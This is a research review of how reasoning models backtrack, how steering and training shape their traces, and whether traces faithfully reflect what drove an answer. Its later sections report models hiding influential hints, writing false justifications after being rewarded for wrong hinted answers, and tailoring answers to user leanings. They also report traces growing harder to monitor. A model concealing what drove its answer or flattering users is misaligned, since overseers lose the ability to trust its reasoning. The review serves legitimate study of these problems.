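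In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) calculated directions for backtracking in R1-Distill-Llama-8B using only activations from before the word that marks the turn. The best direction came from 8 to 13 tokens before that word, usually around the start of the previous sentence.

They also checked whether this direction simply raises the score of "wait" or "but", by applying the model's final scoring step to the direction on its own to see which words it favours. It favoured neither word. Directions from later layers did favour them, but were worse at producing backtracking.

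Ward and colleagues then fed the same traces to Llama-3.1-8B, the base model the reasoning model was built from, and computed a direction from its activations. This direction had a cosine similarity of 0.74 with the reasoning model's direction, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are unrelated. It made the reasoning model backtrack about as much as the reasoning model's own direction did, but neither direction made the base model backtrack. The researchers conclude that reasoning training repurposed a representation the base model already had.

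Nobody knows what the direction represents. The base model was reading text that the reasoning model had written, so it may be a feature of that text, such as a sentence that seems to settle a point and invites an objection. Without steering, the direction was also active through much of the trace, and the model sometimes backtracked when the direction was inactive. Ward and colleagues suspect that it is one of several signals involved in backtracking.

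They measured backtracking as the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm", and adding random noise to the activations also raised that share. An increase in "wait" under steering is therefore weaker evidence than a decrease, since almost any disturbance might cause some increase.

*Characterizing Backtracking in CoT through Internal Probes and Surface-Level Features* (2026) gives further evidence for an early signal. It finds that probes predict backtracking better than surface features of the text do. When set to raise false alarms on 5% of other steps, the best probes caught 47% of the backtracks that were about to begin. Backtracking made up 3 to 10% of the steps. If the share were 5%, such a probe would catch about 23 of the 50 backtracks in 1,000 steps and raise about 48 false alarms, so only about a third of its alarms would be right.

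The comparison doesn't quite establish the paper's inference that backtracking reflects a structured internal state and not just superficial wording. A probe may do better because activations carry information about everything the model has read and written, including content that the surface features don't capture.

### Confidence and stopping

In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues studied what happens right after an answer proposal, which is a sentence that states a candidate answer and after which the model could plausibly stop. They used three models with 32 billion parameters (Olmo 3, Qwen 3 and a Qwen model trained on R1's output) and five sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. Depending on the model, 84 to 89% of traces contained only one distinct answer, yet the model proposed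 it 5 to 9 times on average. A word such as "Wait" or "But" immediately followed more than half of the earlier proposals, but under 2% of the final ones.

The researchers measured stated confidence by adding the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" after a proposal and averaging the possible digits, weighted by their probabilities. The correlation between this rating and stopping was 0.15 across all proposals. It could have been at most 0.59, because each trace has many proposals but only one is final. In traces that ended in a wrong answer, there was practically no correlation (0.01).

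The researchers then fitted one direction to stated confidence, using 100 proposals with high ratings and 100 with low ones. They fitted another to commitment, using final and earlier proposals. They steered a single token in both directions and measured the gap between the two results. The table gives the gaps for Olmo, Qwen and the R1-trained model, in that order.

| Direction fitted to | Probability of a backtracking word | Stated confidence (0 to 9) |
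|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.59, 0.65, 0.74 | 4.7, 4.3, 6.1 |
| Commitment | 0.56, 0.64, 0.81 | 1.1, 1.2, 0.6 |

The confidence direction strongly affected both the rating and backtracking, while the commitment direction strongly affected only backtracking. This suggests that the confidence direction acts on something earlier in the process that both the rating and backtracking depend on. The two directions are nearly orthogonal, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03.

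The researchers fitted the confidence direction at the end of the added sentence and the commitment direction at the end of the proposal, which gave each an advantage on the outcome measured at its own position. This can't account for the whole asymmetry, because the confidence direction also worked well at the other position. The tendency of confident proposals to come late doesn't explain the effect on backtracking. Choosing confident and doubtful proposals from similar points in the trace removed 83% of the difference in position, and a new direction fitted to those proposals kept 89% of the effect.

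When Cheng and colleagues steered every token after a mid-trace proposal towards confidence, the model made 4.2 fewer further proposals on average and wrote 1,323 fewer tokens. Overall accuracy fell by at most 0.6 percentage points. Without steering, Olmo proposed 107 for one competition problem, then wrote that the answer might be smaller because it was an Olympiad problem. With steering towards confidence, it wrote instead that it had consistently arrived at 107, and stopped. Steering towards doubt added 4.8 proposals and 2,511 tokens.

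The small change in accuracy is the net result of two opposite effects. Steering towards confidence reduced the share of wrong proposals that Olmo later corrected, from 16% to 11%, on problems that the model had solved at some point. It also reduced the share of right proposals that Olmo later spoiled, from 7% to 4%, on problems where another run had ended in a wrong answer. The R1-trained model showed a similar pattern, while Qwen changed very little.

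The effect also depends on when the push begins. A weak push from the first token shortened traces by 8 to 20%, but Olmo's accuracy fell by 2.3 points on average. Starting the push after the first 5,000 tokens recovered most of the lost accuracy but kept only about half of the reduction in length. Cheng and colleagues suggest that early confidence makes the model skip backtracking where it would have been useful.

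### A signal for being on the right track

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for a more general signal, the model's estimate of whether its current approach will succeed. To find it, they had Claude Opus 4.6 write 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule and learns after each attempt only whether it succeeded. They did not use any examples of backtracking.

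The researchers fed the conversations to Qwen3-8B and used the first paragraph written after the player had worked out the rule. For example, if the rule is to include a dash and the player writes "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it", the player satisfies the rule at the dash. For each conversation, they subtracted the average activations before that point from the average after it, then averaged these differences over all the conversations.

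On competition mathematics problems, traces with a backtracking phrase had lower readings along this direction than traces without one, at the same distance into the trace. The reading also dropped sharply just before the phrase. Steering towards high value made backtracking rarer and made the model more likely to say that its answer would be correct. Steering the other way did the reverse. When the researchers asked instead whether the answer was incorrect, the effect on "yes" flipped, so the direction doesn't just make the model more likely to say "yes".

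Steering towards high value also made the model write shorter programs with fewer comments. This is good evidence that the direction affects more than how often the model writes "Wait", since a confident programmer might explain less.

It is less clear that the direction measures the chance of success. The words after the dash always come later in the paragraph than those before it, so position may have influenced this direction too. Changing every variable name to a single letter leaves a program correct, but in the code results, the reading separated renamed programs from the originals more clearly than it separated programs with bugs from correct ones. The direction may therefore track how normal the code looks rather than whether it works.

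Training can also change the reading for reasons unrelated to the task. Jiang and colleagues trained versions of the model to always pick a particular word from a list, such as "grapefruit", and the reading at that word rose. When asked to use the word in function and variable names, these models wrote fewer comments, although the word had nothing to do with whether the program was right.

### Removing the signal

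Cheng and Jiang added directions to the activations. *Backtracking is Decorative* (2026) reports the effect of removing the internal signal that drives a change of approach. In several model families, on both mathematical and other problems, backtracking fell by roughly half and accuracy stayed the same. The paper concludes that backtracking is not part of how reinforcement learning improves reasoning.

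The paper also reports that the model decides to backtrack before it writes "Wait" or "Actually". When the next word is sampled, the activations can determine only its probability. But Cheng and colleagues found that the probability of a backtracking word after an answer proposal was usually close to 0 or 1, so sampling often has little effect on whether one appears.

The word "decorative" in the title overstates the result. About half of the backtracking remained, and that half may include the turns that correct mistakes. Unchanged accuracy could also mean that the model corrected fewer mistakes but changed fewer right answers to wrong ones, as Olmo did under steering. The experiment does show that models can backtrack much less without becoming less accurate on average.

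The paper maps the mechanism in one model as four parts. A "sensor" and an evaluator, which tracks whether the work so far is correct, feed into a gate, and a fourth part then produces the word that starts the backtracking. Reinforcement learning adds the gate, while the base model already has the other three parts. The gate combines its two inputs differently depending on the subject, and preregistered predictions of the combination's sign were correct in every subject tested. An evaluator of this kind would make backtracking depend on the state of the problem.

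The gate is spread over many directions at once, and steering along a few of them does not reproduce it. This may be compatible with the studies in which a single direction controls backtracking. Pushing along that direction could change the gate's input, or could act directly on the part of the model that produces the backtracking word. Either would change how often the model turns back, even though the direction is not the gate.

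### A decision variable or a handle on wording?

A decision variable here means a quantity that varies with the state of the problem and normally helps determine whether the model turns back. Steering can work by changing such a variable or by only making certain words more or less likely, so steering alone can't distinguish the two.

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, used a tool called a crosscoder to split the activations of R1-Distill-Llama-8B into 32,768 features. They selected the 50 that most promoted "wait" as the next word and the 50 that most suppressed it. Strengthening some of the promoting features quickly made the model repeat "WaitWait" without any reasoning, and weakening them made the word disappear. These features probably just control the model's wording.

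In a problem about three prime numbers that add up to 100, strengthening one of the suppressing features sent the model back to its initial approach, and strengthening another made it repeat that it didn't know. Strengthening a third led it to conclude, and weakening that feature made it try again. The researchers tried all 100 features on this one example, so these descriptions of what the features do are tentative. They also strengthened four of the features on 100 mathematics problems. Accuracy was normally 81%. It stayed between 79 and 84% with three of the features but fell to 61% with the fourth, the only one of the four that promotes "wait".

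Cheng and colleagues' two directions also favour different kinds of words. In Olmo, the commitment direction favours "However" and "But" at one end and the start of the marker that ends the reasoning at the other. The confidence direction favours "questionable" and "uncertain" at one end and "flawless" and "perfected" at the other. This suggests that the confidence direction represents an assessment of the answer, though it might only represent a confident tone, which would affect both the rating and the choice to write "Wait".

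Making a backtracking word less likely does not reliably make the model stop reasoning. At points mid-trace where Olmo had proposed an answer and then backtracked, steering one token towards confidence lowered the probability of a backtracking word by 48 percentage points, but the share of runs that ended their reasoning within the next 128 tokens rose by only 10.5 points. When the researchers instead added a confident sentence, such as "Therefore, my final answer is" followed by the answer, that share rose by 16 points, but the probability of a backtracking word hardly changed.

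Readings taken without steering are more informative about what the model normally uses. In Olmo and Qwen, a higher reading on the confidence direction went with stopping (correlations of 0.49 and 0.64, where the maximum possible was 0.87). In the R1-trained model that correlation was zero, although steering worked there too, and a higher reading still went with a lower probability of a backtracking word (−0.46). In that model, the direction looks more like a way to change wording than something that normally governs stopping. Olmo and Qwen had undergone reinforcement learning and the R1-trained model had not, but three models are too few to show that this caused the difference.

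The strength of the push is another reason for caution. In the single-token experiments, Cheng and colleagues usually added a vector as long as the model's activations are on average. In the example with two numbers, that length is about 5, while the confident and doubtful averages are only 3.2 apart. In a real model, the natural difference is probably a much smaller fraction of the activations' length. A continuous push a tenth as strong did shorten traces, so smaller differences may matter too. But Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that steering doesn't guarantee that the model normally uses the direction in this way. A stricter test would take a proposal that led to backtracking and change only its value along this direction, to match that of the final proposal in the same trace.

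A direction that controls whether the model writes a check may not control whether it uses the result. Zhao, Sun and colleagues found that some self-checks had almost no influence on the answer. They also found a direction that affects how much the model relies on a step it has already written. Steering the step's activations one way along this direction increased that reliance, and steering the other way reduced it.

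## Does training teach the moves or only their wording?

A model might write a check and ignore the result because it learned from its training text how checks are worded but not how they work. Reinforcement learning can also make a word more common, because it strengthens whatever appears in traces that reach right answers, even though the word may have contributed nothing to the answer.

### Search traces from the wrong maze

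A trace can help the model that writes it through its content or just through the extra computation. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) treats these as rival explanations. One way to tell which is right is to train a model on traces whose content is useless, as Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) did in *Beyond Semantics*, using traces that a program can check.

They trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes of 30 × 30 cells. Each training example contained a maze, the trace of a search algorithm called A*, and a correct path. A* keeps a list of cells it could explore next and always takes the one with the lowest score:

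$$f = g + h$$

Here $g$ is the number of steps from the start, and $h$ is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. A cell that is 5 steps from the start, and 3 columns and 4 rows from the goal, scores 5 + 7 = 12. The trace records every cell that A* adds to the list or finishes with. A checker replays these entries and rejects the trace if, for example, it enters a wall or its path differs from the model's final answer.

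Other models learned from the same mazes and paths, but with each trace taken from an unrelated maze. The researchers trained each model on 500,000 examples and later applied reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths. The table gives results on new mazes of the same type as those in training.

| Mazes and traces in training | Solved | Valid traces among solved | Solved after reinforcement learning | Valid traces among solved, after |
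|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loops, correct traces | 79.9% | 97.7% | 89.6% | 98.2% |
| No loops, unrelated traces | 83.3% | 0% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Random walls, correct traces | 56.2% | 81.1% | 89.1% | 43.4% |
| Random walls, unrelated traces | 89.1% | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |

The models trained on unrelated traces did better than those trained on correct ones, although the traces they produced always described a different maze from the one being solved. A model trained only on loop-free mazes and paths, without traces, solved just 10%.

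In the random-wall mazes, reinforcement learning raised accuracy, but the share of valid traces fell by nearly half. Most of that drop came from newly solved mazes with invalid traces, since the share of all mazes solved with a valid trace fell only from 46% to 39%. Training rewarded the answer, not the correctness of the search that led to it.

Even the models trained on correct traces had partly learned to imitate the appearance of a search. When the model trained on loop-free mazes was tested on mazes of that type, its trace lengths closely followed those of the real A* traces (rank correlation 0.98). On random-wall mazes, the two lengths were unrelated (0.02).

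It is less clear why unrelated traces help. They may give the model extra computation, but they also contain thousands of tokens about grids, and a model that starts with no knowledge could learn from these which cells are neighbours. Imitating a real search can also introduce errors. Across all the test mazes, 31% of responses from the random-wall model trained on correct traces contained malformed entries, compared with 4% for the one trained on unrelated traces.

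### Does this carry over to larger models?

Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, a model already trained on ordinary text, and wrote the A* traces in English. Correct traces beat unrelated ones on all five types of maze, and unrelated traces did worse than no traces on four of the five. In mazes with many long corridors, the model solved 99.3% with correct traces, 76.6% with unrelated ones and 78.2% with none. These results point in the opposite direction from those of the small models, though the paper describes the two as largely consistent. Qwen3-8B's earlier training may have included mazes, which would explain why it needed so little help from traces on the easier types.

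In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, some of the same researchers then trained small models on computer-generated arithmetic word problems. The training problems took up to 15 operations, and the tests included longer ones. A model that always answered 0 would be right about 15% of the time.

| Traces in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% |
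| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% |
| From an unrelated problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% |

The 81.7% is unimpressive compared with the result for the model that wrote no trace. Unrelated traces didn't help here, and on long problems the models that wrote them scored close to chance. Light scrambling did no harm, although it made every trace fail the check, so a trace can be useful without being a valid derivation. But most of a lightly scrambled trace is still intact work on the right problem.

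The difference probably comes from the form of the answer. A path through a maze is a long list of moves, so the model can work out the path while writing the answer. The answer to a word problem is a single number, so a model that needs a dozen intermediate results can write them only in the trace.

The maze experiment therefore shows that a well-formed trace can accompany right answers and have nothing to do with the problem, but it doesn't show that this is true of large models' traces. Those models learn from text in which the working usually matches the question, and Ballon and colleagues found that giving them a trace for another question rarely helped and often made their performance worse.

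### Four habits

Reinforcement learning can reward a move only if the model already makes it sometimes. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* describes what happens when a model doesn't, using Countdown, the general form of the make-24 puzzle. For example, 32 can be made from 25, 30, 3 and 4 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B both started out poor at the puzzle, but after the same reinforcement learning, Qwen scored about 60% and Llama about 30%.

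A language model counted four behaviors in reasoning traces from Qwen and Llama: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals, and backward chaining (working back from the target). Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model showed more of them than the smaller Llama, but still backtracked little.

To test whether the habits caused the difference, the researchers first trained Llama on Countdown examples that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display them. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched Qwen. Examples with an empty trace, or with placeholder tokens of the same length, left it at 30 to 35%, so extra tokens alone were not enough. In the mazes, by contrast, even unrelated traces helped.

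Surprisingly, Llama did just as well with examples that showed the habits but ended in wrong answers as it did with correct solutions. The researchers conclude that the habits matter more than correctness, which is fair if correctness means the final answer. But a Countdown trace can fail to reach its target and still contain sensible checks. For example, "8 × 35 is 280, which is too high" is true and a good reason to drop that product. Llama was probably still learning from checks that worked. To show that the wording is enough, the researchers would have had to put the same phrases in places where they made no sense.

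Two further observations suggest that reinforcement learning selects moves by their usefulness. When the examples had taught Llama all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking and weakened the other two. Late in its training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "too high" and tried one combination after another until one worked. It still seems to have checked each combination, but it pruned the failures without saying so.

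The habits can also come from ordinary text. Before the reinforcement learning, the researchers trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical web pages, rewritten to keep the habits. Llama again matched Qwen, while training on similar pages without the habits helped little.

### What does reinforcement learning add?

If Qwen has the habits from the start, reinforcement learning may mainly teach it when to use them. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested this by building hybrids of a base model and the reasoning model made from it:

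1. They sorted the sentences in the reasoning model's traces into 5 to 15 categories, using its activations.
2. For each category, they trained a direction that steers the base model towards that kind of step.
3. The base model then solved problems with the reasoning model running alongside. Whenever the two would have chosen different tokens, the reasoning model's activations determined which direction to add.

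They measured how much of the gap between the two models the hybrid closed:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning model} - \text{base}}$$

Three of the reasoning models come from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. Their results on MATH-500 were:

| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | reinforcement learning only | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
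| R1-Distill-32B | R1's output | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | example traces, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Average recovery over three sets of mathematics problems was about 76% for the four models trained with reinforcement learning only, and 11% for the five that had learned from example traces, including QwQ-32B. In the two pairs the researchers tested, recovery fell from about 77% to between 20 and 28% when they added the direction of a random category instead of the chosen one, so which move the model makes at a given point matters a great deal.

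Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use moves, while training on example traces teaches it new ones. The first claim is well supported for the four models behind it, but they all start from Qwen2.5, which already had the four habits, and Llama might have had more to learn. The second claim is weaker because, as the researchers acknowledge, low recovery could also mean that the method failed to find the right directions. Recovery was about zero for Llama-3.1-8B, which fits Ward and colleagues' finding that steering didn't make the same base model backtrack.

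An even smaller intervention can work. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), Wang, Dravid and colleagues made the base model Olmo-3-7B begin each response with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay". Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%, slightly above the 75% of a version trained with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised the probability of this opening from 0.14 to 0.65, and after the first two tokens the trained and untrained models made similar predictions from the same text. Longer responses don't explain the gain, because some other openings produced responses about twice as long and did worse than no fixed opening.

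Calling Olmo a "base model" is slightly misleading, because a late stage of its ordinary training included many machine-written reasoning traces, 83% of which began with "Okay". Earlier training had therefore already taught Olmo much of what reinforcement learning seemed to add. In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers found no opening that worked.

Reinforcement learning can also improve the content of a trace. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) compared three successive versions of an Olmo model on long additions. Each version wrote traces, and all three then answered from each set. The three versions did about equally well when given the same traces, and all did better with traces from the final version, the only one trained with reinforcement learning. Probes could read the carried digits from the activations about as well before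 this training as after it. Reinforcement learning seems to have improved what the model writes, not what it represents internally or how well it uses a given text.

This appears to conflict with the finding that only the opening changes, but the two studies started from models at different stages of training. Wang and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, whose main weakness was that it often failed to begin reasoning. Dalton's model had already been through two other stages of training, so it may have had more to gain from better steps. Dalton also focused on traces that finished. The final version finished fewer, so some of its advantage could be due to easier problems.

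### A word that switches backtracking on

An opening word can also strongly affect whether a model backtracks. Wang and colleagues examined 2,000 responses for each opening and found checking phrases in 97% of those that began with "Okay" and 5% of those that began with "To".

They then replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a sample of Olmo's late training data and repeated that stage of training. Before the change, responses forced to begin with "Chicken" were right 2.4% of the time. Afterwards they were right 37.2% of the time, close to the 38.3% for "Okay". So a word with no relevant meaning can still start useful reasoning. The effect also depends on the word's position. Inserting "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph nearly doubled accuracy, while inserting it later lowered accuracy.

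Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, found the same kind of switch in two small models trained on a mix of traces from DeepSeek-V3, which mostly works straight through a problem, and R1, which backtracks. Starting with "Okay" or "Alright" led to long responses with backtracking, while starting with "To" led to short, linear ones.

When the first word wasn't chosen for them, the models often used the wrong style. On sums such as 6 + 3 in base 7 (the answer is 12), they mostly worked straight through, but starting with "Okay" improved their results by up to 60%. When asked for the capital of a country, they tended to reason at length, but did better when they started with "To". Their style depended more on irrelevant words in the question than on what the problem required. This kind of backtracking often helps, but it does badly on the second test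 for a decision.

The researchers blame training data that shows which approach someone took but not why. They tested this with a set of solutions, half written in ordinary language and half in Python. When each problem came with only one kind of solution, the models became increasingly sure of one style for each problem. Their first attempts improved, but with further training the models became less likely to solve a problem at least once in many attempts. This decline was small when each problem came with both kinds of solution.

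### Can a model learn to branch too much?

Students can inherit a teacher's style even when every example is correct. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, collected correct traces from R1 and gpt-oss-120b on the same 500,000 or so mathematics problems and trained four base models on each set. In all four cases, the students of gpt-oss-120b did better on average, by about 5 percentage points for the three Qwen models and 21 for Llama-3.1-8B.

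R1 proposed a new idea in 33.3% of its steps, compared with 22.5% for gpt-oss-120b, and often followed one proposal with another without working out the first. Qwen3-8B picked up this habit from R1's traces. To see whether it did harm, Li and colleagues removed some of R1's traces and trained Qwen3-8B again:

| R1 traces used in training | Average accuracy on five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| All | 57.4% |
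| Without the fifth that branches most | 59.4% |
| Without the fifth that branches least | 56.4% |
| Without the longest fifth | 54.5% |

The last row shows that the gain doesn't come from dropping long traces. But the researchers identified branching by words such as "Perhaps" and "Alternatively", so this experiment can't separate the effect of the branches from the effect of their wording. Another experiment points to the branches themselves. Deleting a random tenth of the steps from every trace did little harm to models trained on R1's traces and more to models trained on gpt-oss-120b's, which suggests that more of R1's steps contributed nothing to the solution.

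Differences in training and task may explain why Llama gained from learning to backtrack while R1's students gained from seeing less branching. Llama started with almost no backtracking, whereas R1's students had plenty of examples of branching. The tasks also differed, and wide exploration seems to help more in number puzzles than in competition mathematics. Llama later went through reinforcement learning, which weakened the habits that didn't help. R1's students had no such stage to correct the mix of habits they had copied.

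## What can mislead a reader of traces?

A trace may omit whatever determined the model's answer and can still look like a complete derivation. Researchers find such omissions by adding something to the prompt that influences the answer and checking whether the trace mentions it.

### Hints that go unmentioned

In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer. Some hints were neutral, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. Others were more worrying, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, followed by the answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time on average and R1 39% of the time. For the group of hints that included the unauthorised access message, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. A long trace is not necessarily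 a complete one, since the traces that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it.

Anthropic used reinforcement learning to reward Claude for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The model learned to do this in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test scenarios it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. It often wrote an argument for the wrong answer.

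The rates of 25% and 39% may be too low. Some hints pointed to the right answer, and a model that switched to that answer may have solved the question on its second attempt, and so had no influence to report. The rates also depend on who judges the traces. In *Lie to Me* (2026), a later study of hints, the judges had to decide whether the trace relied on the hint or only mentioned it. They saw only the first 4,000 characters of each trace (roughly 700 words), so they would have missed any later discussion of the hint. Anthropic adds that its questions were easy enough to answer without written reasoning. On harder tasks, a model may be unable to reach the answer without writing down what it relied on.

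*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from a question to an answer, one through the trace and one that bypasses it. A trace can contain everything needed to reach the answer even if the model bypassed it. Checking that a trace's argument is sound and leads to the answer therefore doesn't show that the model used it.

### The same answer to opposite questions

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found unfaithful reasoning without planting misleading cues in the prompts. They asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", where one answer should be yes and the other no. The models sometimes answered yes to both or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time.

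When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always gave the correct answer, no. The trace shown in the paper bases this answer on India being in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. When the researchers asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, the model wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 runs. In one of these runs, the stated reason was that the two places are too far apart for "south" to mean anything.

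The researchers sampled each question ten times. They flagged a pair only if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched the model's general lean towards yes or no on that kind of question. They flagged 13.5% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for R1 and only two pairs (0.04%) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget. When they sampled many more responses from the eight models with the lowest rates, about three-quarters of the flagged pairs still met the criteria.

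Arcuschin and colleagues think that the models lean towards one answer and then write a justification for it. Probes could partly detect this leaning from the activations before the reasoning began, which fits that explanation. But the order of the names might also change which facts the models recall, and those facts might lead to the answer, so the researchers don't regard the cause as settled. In either case, each trace looks reasonable alone, and the problem shows only when someone compares many answers to both questions.

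### Preferences that arrive through a tool

Models that work as agents also read emails, notes and search results, which they receive through tools. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether this changes what appears in a trace. They asked 15 open-weight models for a view on questions such as whether a county should resettle Afghan refugees, and included a cue about the user's leaning. The cue was either a plain summary of the leaning or raw material, such as emails, that implied it, and the same text appeared either in the user's message or in a tool's output.

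A judge then looked for answers that took the user's side without any stated intention in the trace to tailor them. All 15 models gave such answers more often when the cue came through a tool, by 3 to 21 percentage points. A second judge, from another model family, found the same main patterns but more stated intentions in every model, so the differences are more reliable than the absolute rates.

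Part of the gap could come from tools having less influence, rather than from poorer reporting. Suppose that a model reports every influence, and that an uninfluenced answer takes the user's side half the time by chance. If a cue in the user's message sways 20 of 100 answers, those 20 mention the cue, and 40 of the other 80 agree with the user by chance. If the same cue in a tool's output sways none, 50 agree by chance. The share of all answers that agree without mentioning the cue rises from 40% to 50%, although the model has omitted nothing. Gema and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping only questions on which the model took no firm position without the cue, but they can't remove it entirely, because a model that hedges in one run may take a side in the next.

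Gema and colleagues also measured how much the trace helps a reader. GPT-5.6-Luna, another language model, rated how much the model had tailored each response to the user. It scored the tailored response in a pair above the untailored one 71 to 73% of the time. Removing the trace and leaving only the conversation and the answer lowered this rate by 1 to 2 percentage points when the cue was in the user's message, and had no detectable effect when the cue came through a tool.

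Traces may also become less informative as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*).

### Summaries in place of traces

Often the reader doesn't have the trace. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Thinking*, states that the text Anthropic returns is never the raw chain of thought. A different model summarizes the reasoning, and many recent Claude models return an empty field unless the developer asks for that summary. An empty field therefore doesn't mean the model answered without reasoning. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) surveys seven providers as of March 2026 and lists DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral as returning raw reasoning.

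A study that mixes summaries with full traces may mistake the effects of summarising for differences between the models. Suppose two models each check their work ten times per trace. One provider returns the full text, and the other returns a summary that keeps three of the ten checks. The first model will seem to check more than three times as often. If the summary also shortens the calculations to a tenth of their length, checks will make up a larger share of the second model's text, and a comparison of shares will make the second model seem to check more.

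Some of the traces in *ReasonOps* are probably summaries. Lee, Queen and Zou describe all their traces as raw, including the roughly one-sixth from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. But Anthropic's October 2025 documentation, *Extended thinking*, covers both models and states that Claude 4 models return summaries. Some of the Claude traces may still be complete, because Anthropic may have returned short ones nearly in full and offered full access on request.

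All seven types of move also occur in the ten other models, so the finding that they recur across models doesn't depend on the Claude traces. The fingerprints are less secure, because the summariser could have produced the heavy use of grounding in both Claude models. A shared summariser could also help explain why the classifier attributed 21 to 26% of each Claude model's traces to the other.

Other datasets avoid the problem by leaving such models out. Gema and colleagues used only open-weight models, as did ReasoningFlow, and the four-in-a-row study analysed only models whose full traces were available. Their results may therefore not apply to the leading proprietary models.

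Researchers also create gaps when they discard traces that hit a length limit, as Lee, Queen and Zou did. Suppose 10 of 100 attempts backtrack 60 times each and hit the limit, while the other 90 backtrack 10 times each and finish. The average is 15 backtracks with the unfinished attempts and 10 without them. Unfinished attempts are mostly failures, so dropping them makes failure look less closely tied to backtracking than it is.

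### Longer traces contain more of every move

Suppose a model writes "Wait" once every 500 tokens, whatever it is doing. If its correct traces average 2,000 tokens and its incorrect ones 6,000, the correct traces will average 4 uses of the word and the incorrect ones 12. A study that measures reconsideration by counting "Wait" will find three times as much in the incorrect traces, although the rate per token is the same.

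Recording only whether a move occurs has the same problem. If each step has a 5% chance of being a backtrack, a trace of 10 steps has a 40% chance of containing at least one, and a trace of 50 steps has a 92% chance.

Dividing counts by trace length doesn't always help, because some moves occur a fixed number of times. If every trace has five setup steps, they make up 25% of a 20-step trace and 5% of a 100-step trace. A researcher might conclude that careful setup leads to short traces, even though every trace has the same number of setup steps.

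A trace's length can also affect the judge. When Gema and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of the GPT-OSS models, unexplained agreement with the user fell. The models agreed with the user about as often as before, but the judge more often found a stated intention to do so in their traces. The traces were also several times longer, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the models had become more likely to state the intention or the judge had just had more text in which to find it.

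Lee, Queen and Zou report that a rule based only on length ranked a right attempt above a wrong attempt at the same problem 55% of the time, compared with 70% for the network that read the sequence of moves. Length therefore doesn't account for most of what the network picked up.

### Mixing easy and hard problems

A correlation can reverse when a study pools problems of different difficulty. In this invented example, traces with backtracking do better on both kinds of problem:

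| | With backtracking | Without backtracking |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 19 of 20 right (95%) | 72 of 80 right (90%) |
| Hard problems | 24 of 80 right (30%) | 4 of 20 right (20%) |
| All problems | 43 of 100 right (43%) | 76 of 100 right (76%) |

In the bottom row, backtracking looks very harmful because the model backtracks mostly on hard problems, where it usually fails anyway. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

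Something similar seems to have happened with trace length. *ReasonOps* fitted a rule that predicts correctness from length, using MATH-500 traces pooled across problems. Among attempts at the same problem, the rule ranked the right attempt above the wrong one only 41% of the time. A score below 50% suggests that the relation between length and correctness reverses when the comparison is within a problem, though some of the shortfall may be due to chance.

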